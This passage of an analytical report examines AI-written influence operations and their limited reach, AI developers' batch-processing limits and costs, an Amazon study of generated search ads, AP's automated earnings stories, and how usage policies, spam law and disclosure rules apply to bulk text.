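| LKM's news sites | Continuing investigations of influence operations | Two | Little engagement, and no spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts |
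| Bangladeshi videos | Internal investigations | Three | Matching videos on several channels and three platforms, with no evidence of a wider audience |
| Kenyan posts | Tip from OpenAI | One | Fake accounts and local influencers on one platform |

The scale measures spread across communities and platforms, not the number of people reached. The Bangladeshi videos rank above LKM's 8,913 articles because matching videos appeared on several platforms, whether or not they reached more people.

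Anthropic's evidence about audience is weakest for Bangladesh, because it couldn't identify all the channels that carried the videos and so couldn't count all their views. For Kenya, it says that the posts failed to reach or influence "any real people". However, Anthropic can't see what happens to text once customers use it elsewhere, and the local influencers presumably had some real followers. Low reach is plausible in all three cases, but it is harder to believe that the posts reached nobody.

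AI-written posts can do badly because the accounts that post them have few followers, as one batch of tweets shows. OpenAI found that a user linked to Rybar, a Russian media network, had generated seven tweets from a single prompt, and that six accounts had posted six of them. The most popular tweet got over 150,000 views from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular got 57 views from an account with 827 followers.

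- 150,000 views ÷ 57 views ≈ 2,600
- 600,000 followers ÷ 827 followers ≈ 730

The larger account had about 730 times as many followers and got about 2,600 times as many views, so its size could explain most of the gap in views. The comparison is better controlled than most because one model wrote all the tweets from the same prompt. But the tweets come from a single batch, and the operators may have given the best one to the largest account.

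LKM used many new X accounts to promote 70 new, unknown sites. The operation that OpenAI investigated after a lead from Meta instead placed articles on established African news sites, which already had readers. OpenAI found 53 articles under the byline of Dr Manuel Godsin, an academic who doesn't seem to exist. These may well have had more readers than LKM's thousands of articles, though OpenAI gives no readership figures.

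However, an outlet with few followers can still start a story that spreads widely. allAfrica's *How a Disinformation Network Is Destabilising the Alliance of Sahel States* describes outlets with small followings, including one with 2,000 followers on X and 20,000 on Facebook, whose campaigns reached millions of users. Journalists sometimes repeated their false stories.

NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, counted 55.8 million views for five false stories about France from a Russian operation. NewsGuard's European editor said that the operation had not yet used a network of fake local news sites in France at that point. It added 139 of them later. The view count therefore shows how far a false story can spread, but not how many people read sites like LKM's.

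### Harm without readers

Low reach limits how many people a false story misleads directly, but search engines and chatbots may still spread its claims. Thomas Germain got AI tools to call him a champion hot dog eater by publishing one page on his own website. A chatbot that drew on LKM's sites could similarly repeat their claims to people who had never visited them, and counts of likes and reposts wouldn't capture this. There is no evidence that this happened, but LKM did write its articles to rank well in search results.

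Low reach also doesn't mean that an operator will give up, because the articles cost so little. Suppose each one has a 1 in 5,000 chance of spreading widely, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the 8,913 succeeds is then:

- 1 − (4,999 ÷ 5,000)^8,913 ≈ 83%

The assumption that each article succeeds or fails independently is doubtful, since 127 articles on a site with no visitors may all fail for the same reason. An operator who trusts the calculation would still keep publishing.

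The customers may keep paying as well, because they too may be deceived. OpenAI observed that the Argentine operation seemed designed more to create the appearance of engagement than to achieve it. A retailer that sees 50 cheerful posts about its shoes may conclude that the campaign is working, even if the person it hired posted all of them.

These cases can't show how often content farms fail. Anthropic says that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found and that the cases "aren't typical misuse". It describes nine influence operations but banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026.

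The published cases could overstate or understate how many people such operations usually reach. Notable operations are probably larger and better organised than most, so the typical one may reach even fewer people. But the operations developers catch may be clumsier than those they miss, and a banned operation might have gained a larger audience if it had continued. Anthropic also has some interest in publishing cases that it stopped before they did much damage.

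## Where writing in bulk is allowed

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ban accounts for mass-producing fake news, but they also sell batch processing, which lets customers order tens of thousands of texts at half the standard price. Results usually arrive within 24 hours.

### Up to 200,000 requests in one file

The companies' guides for programmers set different limits and recommend different uses. OpenAI publishes *Batch API*, and Anthropic publishes *Batch processing*. Google publishes *Batch inference with Gemini* for its cloud service and *Batch API* for the separate Gemini API.

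| Service | Largest single batch | Writing jobs that the guide recommends |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 requests or 200 MB | None |
| Anthropic | 100,000 requests or 256 MB | Product descriptions, article summaries, book-length drafts |
| Google Cloud | 200,000 requests | Product descriptions, social media posts, article summaries, translations |
| Gemini API | A 2 GB file | None |

OpenAI recommends batch processing for testing models, classifying data and preparing documents for search. It probably doesn't object to bulk writing, since The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces Batch API with up to 50% discount for asynchronous tasks* listed summaries and translations among the uses at launch. Google's *Batch Mode in the Gemini API* (Loher and Dharmadhikari, 2025) mentions "bulk content generation", but its example is a company that uses Gemini to label video advertisements, a task that is mostly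 reading.

Google Cloud's suggestion of social media posts is the most surprising, because in 2021 OpenAI didn't even allow tools that generated tweets. A chain with 500 branches could use a batch of posts to announce each branch's holiday opening hours, but the Kenyan operator who ordered posts 50 at a time could use one too.

Customers sending requests in bulk are usually limited by how much text they can have in the queue, rather than by the number of requests. OpenAI lets a customer create 2,000 batches an hour, which in theory allows 100 million requests. According to OpenAI's *Batch API FAQ*, the company caps the input text a customer can have waiting for most models, and the cap depends on the customer's usage tier. Google's published caps for the Gemini API let a new paying customer queue 10 million tokens with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. The cap rises to 500 million once the customer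 has paid $100 and three days have passed since the first payment.

A shop with 40,000 products and 300 tokens of data and instructions for each would need 12 million tokens, so it would have to split its first order in two. At the batch prices of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, descriptions of 100 words each would cost:

- 40,000 × 300 tokens = 12 million input tokens, or $0.60
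- 40,000 × 100 words ÷ 0.75 words per token ≈ 5.33 million output tokens, or $1.33

The total is $1.93. A content farm would pay the same rates, and nothing in the limits separates the two customers.

### 150,000 advertisements from a retailer's catalogue

*LLMs for Customized Marketing Content Generation and Evaluation at Scale* (Liu, Haque and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that Amazon researchers built to write search advertisements for an online retailer. For each search term, the system looks up matching products and gives their titles and descriptions to Claude Haiku, which writes headlines and short descriptions. A second request shortens them, because headlines must be under 30 characters.

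The first version found products by comparing the meaning of the search term with the catalogue, and reviewers rejected 15% of its advertisements. For "Stanley Cup", it wrote about ice hockey when shoppers wanted a fashionable drinking cup. Most of the rejections came from giving the model the wrong product data. When the researchers switched to the products that the retailer's own search page showed for each term, the rejection rate fell to 2.79%.

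That second figure comes from people who reviewed all 150,000 texts for 10,000 search terms. They rejected about 4,185, nearly half of them for irrelevance and 14% for exaggerated claims. The researchers also checked a sample of the reviewers' decisions and found that 3% of the acceptances and 29% of the rejections were mistakes. If the sample was typical, the true share of bad advertisements was higher than 2.79%:

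- 97.21% accepted × 3% wrongly ≈ 2.9%
- 2.79% rejected × 71% rightly ≈ 2.0%
- total ≈ 4.9%

The reviewers probably let through more bad advertisements than they caught, even though they had clear instructions and only a line or two to read each time.

Liu and colleagues also built an automatic checker that cost 200 times less than human review. It agreed with the reviewers on 89.57% of the texts, but a program that approved everything would have agreed on 97.21%, because the reviewers rejected only 2.79%. The checker accepted more than half of the texts they rejected, or 1.53% of all texts, and it rejected 8.9% of all texts that they had accepted. The researchers concluded that people still had to set its thresholds.

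In a live test, the new advertisements got 8% more clicks on phones and 9% more on computers than template-based ones. The search engine also showed them more often, and the share of viewers who clicked did not change significantly. The retailer gained from the extra clicks, but the test is weak evidence that shoppers found the new advertisements more useful.

Liu and colleagues don't mention any notice telling shoppers that a model wrote the text. Shoppers may not care, since they can already see from an advertisement who is selling to them.

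### Earnings reports that nobody reads first

The Associated Press (AP), a news agency, began automating its reports on company earnings in 2014. Output rose from about 300 stories a quarter to 3,700, according to *AP uses automation to increase story output tenfold*. Zacks Investment Research supplied the figures, and software from Automated Insights put them into templates that AP's editors had built. Nieman Lab reports that the stories went straight to AP's customers without human intervention, though journalists watched for errors and corrected them.

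Automating earnings stories this way was safer than it would be with a language model, because the software could use only sentences that an editor had prepared. AP could check the templates once instead of every story. In AP's own announcement, White's *Automated earnings stories multiply*, the editor overseeing the project said that the automated stories had far fewer errors than the ones people used to write. *AP boosts its automated earnings story output* (Roush, 2015) reprints her answer but gives no error rate.

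The remaining errors could be large. According to Talking Biz News, AP reported in July 2015 that Netflix's share price had fallen by 71%, because the data didn't account for a seven-for-one stock split. Shareholders now had seven shares for each old one, each worth 29% of the old price, so their investments had roughly doubled.

An error count also misses what a story leaves out, even when every number in it is right. Roush (2017) quotes the journalist Max Frumes, who complained that AP's automated story on the clothing company Under Armour omitted a restructuring, with layoffs, that would cost at least $110 million.

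AP told its readers that the stories were automated. Each one ended with a line naming Automated Insights and Zacks, so readers who suspected a mistake also knew where to look for it.

### Six orders for text

Bulk writing can be acceptable when the recipients agreed to it, the writer has original data, the text doesn't mislead readers about where it came from, or readers get something useful. The policies' wording suggests the following answers to six typical requests.

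| Order | Deciding feature | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 product descriptions from a shop's own data | Original data | Allowed |
| Translated help pages | Value to the reader | Allowed |
| A newsletter to subscribers | Consent | Allowed, with an exception for politics |
| Unsolicited sales email | Consent | Probably spam, even if lawful |
| 3,000 town pages with only the place name changed | Value to the reader | Against Google's search rules; unclear under the usage policies |
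| Rewritten news from other sites | Honest origin | Forbidden if it is plagiarism; otherwise unclear |

Product descriptions are the easiest case, as long as the data belongs to the shop. But 200 shops may sell the same kettle and receive the same specifications from its manufacturer. If each shop asks a model to reword them, the web ends up with 200 versions of the same facts. The usage policies don't cover this. Calling the descriptions spam would be harsh, because every shop has to describe what it sells.

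A software company that translates 300 help pages into 20 languages publishes 6,000 pages with no new information, but the Polish ones are still valuable to a customer who reads only Polish. Google lists translation as a possible form of scaled content abuse only when the material is copied and has little value. Its earlier rule on automatically generated content was stricter and listed machine translations that nobody had reviewed. A mistranslated page that tells someone to delete the wrong folder is worse than no page, but no usage policy sets a general standard for accuracy.

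The volume of a newsletter hardly matters, because its subscribers have asked for it. The usage policies don't define spam, so they also don't explain what counts as consent. For example, someone who signed up for recipes may not have agreed to hear about life insurance. OpenAI's ban on political campaign emails applies even when the recipients are supporters who signed up for them.

Sales email to strangers fails the test of consent, but the policies don't say how many emails count as bulk. A saleswoman who studies 20 companies' websites and writes to each is doing ordinary business, while AkiraBot did a crude version of the same thing to more than 420,000 websites. The source of the addresses may settle some cases regardless of the number. Anthropic forbids customers to collect or misuse "non-public contact details" without permission, so a roofer who takes homeowners' private addresses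 from a leaked database breaks that rule.

Google's rules on doorways and scaled content fairly clearly prohibit the town pages. Listing all 3,000 towns on one page is no better, because Google gives blocks of text that list cities as an example of keyword stuffing. A plumber who covers a large area could publish a map instead. The town pages clearly violate AI developers' usage policies only if they deceive people, for instance by inventing a local workshop.

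Rewritten news is the hardest of the six cases. Google's rule on scraping covers sites that copy articles, swap in some synonyms and republish them. Anthropic bans plagiarism, and both Anthropic and OpenAI ban infringing intellectual property. But copyright protects an article's wording, not the facts in it, so a site that reports the facts in new sentences and credits the original newspaper may break none of these rules. Newspapers routinely do this with one another's stories. Anthropic recommends batch processing for article summaries but doesn't specify whose articles. A weekly digest of what five local papers wrote about the council could be very useful, and 500 reworded stories about celebrities probably aren't, but the usage policies include no test for distinguishing them.

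### Lawful email that may still be spam

In the United States, the CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 allows commercial email without the recipient's consent, but sets rules that apply to a single email as much as to a million. The sender must not use false sender details or a misleading subject line. Each email must include a postal address and a way to opt out, and must make clear that it is an advertisement unless the recipient agreed to receive it. The sender must honour an opt-out within 10 business days. The maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per email, so a business that breaks the rules in 2,000 emails could in theory face over $100 million in penalties.

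The EU's consent requirement comes from the 2002 ePrivacy Directive, which makes an exception for existing customers. A business that got a customer's address through a sale may use it to advertise its own similar products or services if it offered an opt-out at the time and repeats the offer in every message. A roofer in Munich could therefore write to people whose roofs he has repaired, but would need consent to write to their neighbours.

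The directive gives national governments more freedom when the recipient is a company. Germany generally requires consent in that case too, but France allows marketing to someone's work address if it relates to their job and they can object. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also applies to lists that contain personal addresses, and gives people the right to stop direct marketing at any time.

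A roofer in Ohio who follows every American rule may still break a usage policy's ban on spam. OpenAI separately forbids "illicit activities", and Anthropic forbids customers to violate any applicable law. If "spam" meant only illegal email, those clauses would already cover it, which suggests that both companies also mean some lawful messages. The argument isn't conclusive, because the policies often forbid the same thing twice, but it is strong enough that the roofer shouldn't treat compliance with the law as permission.

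Complying with a developer's policy also doesn't guarantee that bulk writing is legal. OpenAI warns that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements", so a company that has had no trouble with its OpenAI account may still be breaking the law with the email it sends to Germany.

### Telling readers that a model wrote the text

OpenAI's *Sharing & publication policy*, from the GPT-3 period, sets rules for people who publish a book or a collection of stories written partly with the API. They must explain the AI's role in drafting and editing in a foreword or similar place. They must not present the text as wholly human-written or wholly AI-generated, and a human must take responsibility for it. The topics must also comply with OpenAI's content rules, which exclude spam.

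The policy suits novelists much better than retailers, because a catalogue of 40,000 household products has no foreword. It is also unclear how far the policy still applies. OpenAI's *Business Terms*, an older contract for companies, made it binding, but the notice it suggests still credits GPT-3, and the usage policy of November 2026 doesn't mention it. A cautious publisher would follow it anyway, because adding a short notice takes almost no effort.

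Anthropic and Google require less disclosure, since neither has a general rule that customers must label published text as AI-generated. When Anthropic requires disclosure, as it does for chatbots, the customer doesn't have to name Claude.

Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations to disclose that text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The rule would cover a site that automatically publishes articles about a war, but not normally a product description for a kettle. The site's owner could avoid the label only by having somebody check the articles.

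If a service like AP's used a language model, its editors might control the instructions and the data but read none of the 3,700 stories before publication. Whether the stories need a label could depend on whether that counts as "editorial control."

Disclosure does little to separate bulk writing from spam. An honest label at the bottom of 3,000 town pages doesn't make them useful. It mainly helps readers judge how far to trust a text, and readers who don't scroll to the bottom won't see it.

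### Vague rules and precise thresholds

Honest bulk users can reasonably complain that they bear most of the risk of an undefined word. OpenAI reserves the right to withhold access whenever it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users "or anyone else". Rewriting a shop's catalogue every week is unusual activity that an automatic detector may flag, and most of the accounts it flags may be innocent. A wrongful ban also hurts the shop more than a correct one hurts a spammer, who expects to lose accounts and has others ready. The shop may have built its website around one model, and its new products have no descriptions while it waits for an appeal.

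The usual objection to precise rules is that they help spammers avoid investigation. If a developer announced that it would investigate any account that ordered more than 1,000 similar pages a month, a content farm would order 999 from each of several accounts. The operator in Bangladesh already spread 100 batches of fake news over 29 accounts. The shop with 40,000 products has no reason to hide, so it would stay over the limit and be investigated.

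This is a good argument against publishing a page limit, but a weaker one against defining spam. Volume is easy to disguise because it is only a sign of abuse, whereas consent and added value are what the rule is meant to protect. If a developer required bulk emailers to get recipients' permission, a spammer could comply only by getting it, and would then no longer be spamming. Spammers could lie about having permission, but they can do that under a vague rule too.

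Some precise thresholds work reasonably well. Since 2024, Google has required anyone who sends about 5,000 or more emails a day to personal Gmail accounts to keep the share reported as spam below 0.3%. Senders know the limit and can see how close they are to it. The easiest way to stay below it is to email only people who want to hear from them, which is what Google hopes they will do.

Spammers can manipulate even this threshold. One who gets 100 complaints from 10,000 emails has a complaint rate of 1%, and could lower it to 0.3% by sending about 23,333 more emails to accounts he controls. But he would have to create those accounts without Google noticing, which is much harder than ordering 999 pages instead of 1,000.

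An AI developer can't copy the rule directly, because people complain about unwanted email to their email provider and rarely know which model wrote it. It could still ask large customers for evidence that a spammer would struggle to produce, such as complaint rates from their email provider or the product data behind their pages. OpenAI already reviews some partners individually and grants them exceptions to its usage policy. A developer could let bulk publishers request a similar review, so that a shop could explain its 40,000 product descriptions before an automatic system flagged them. However, the developer would have to pay someone to read the explanation, and the order brings in less than two dollars.
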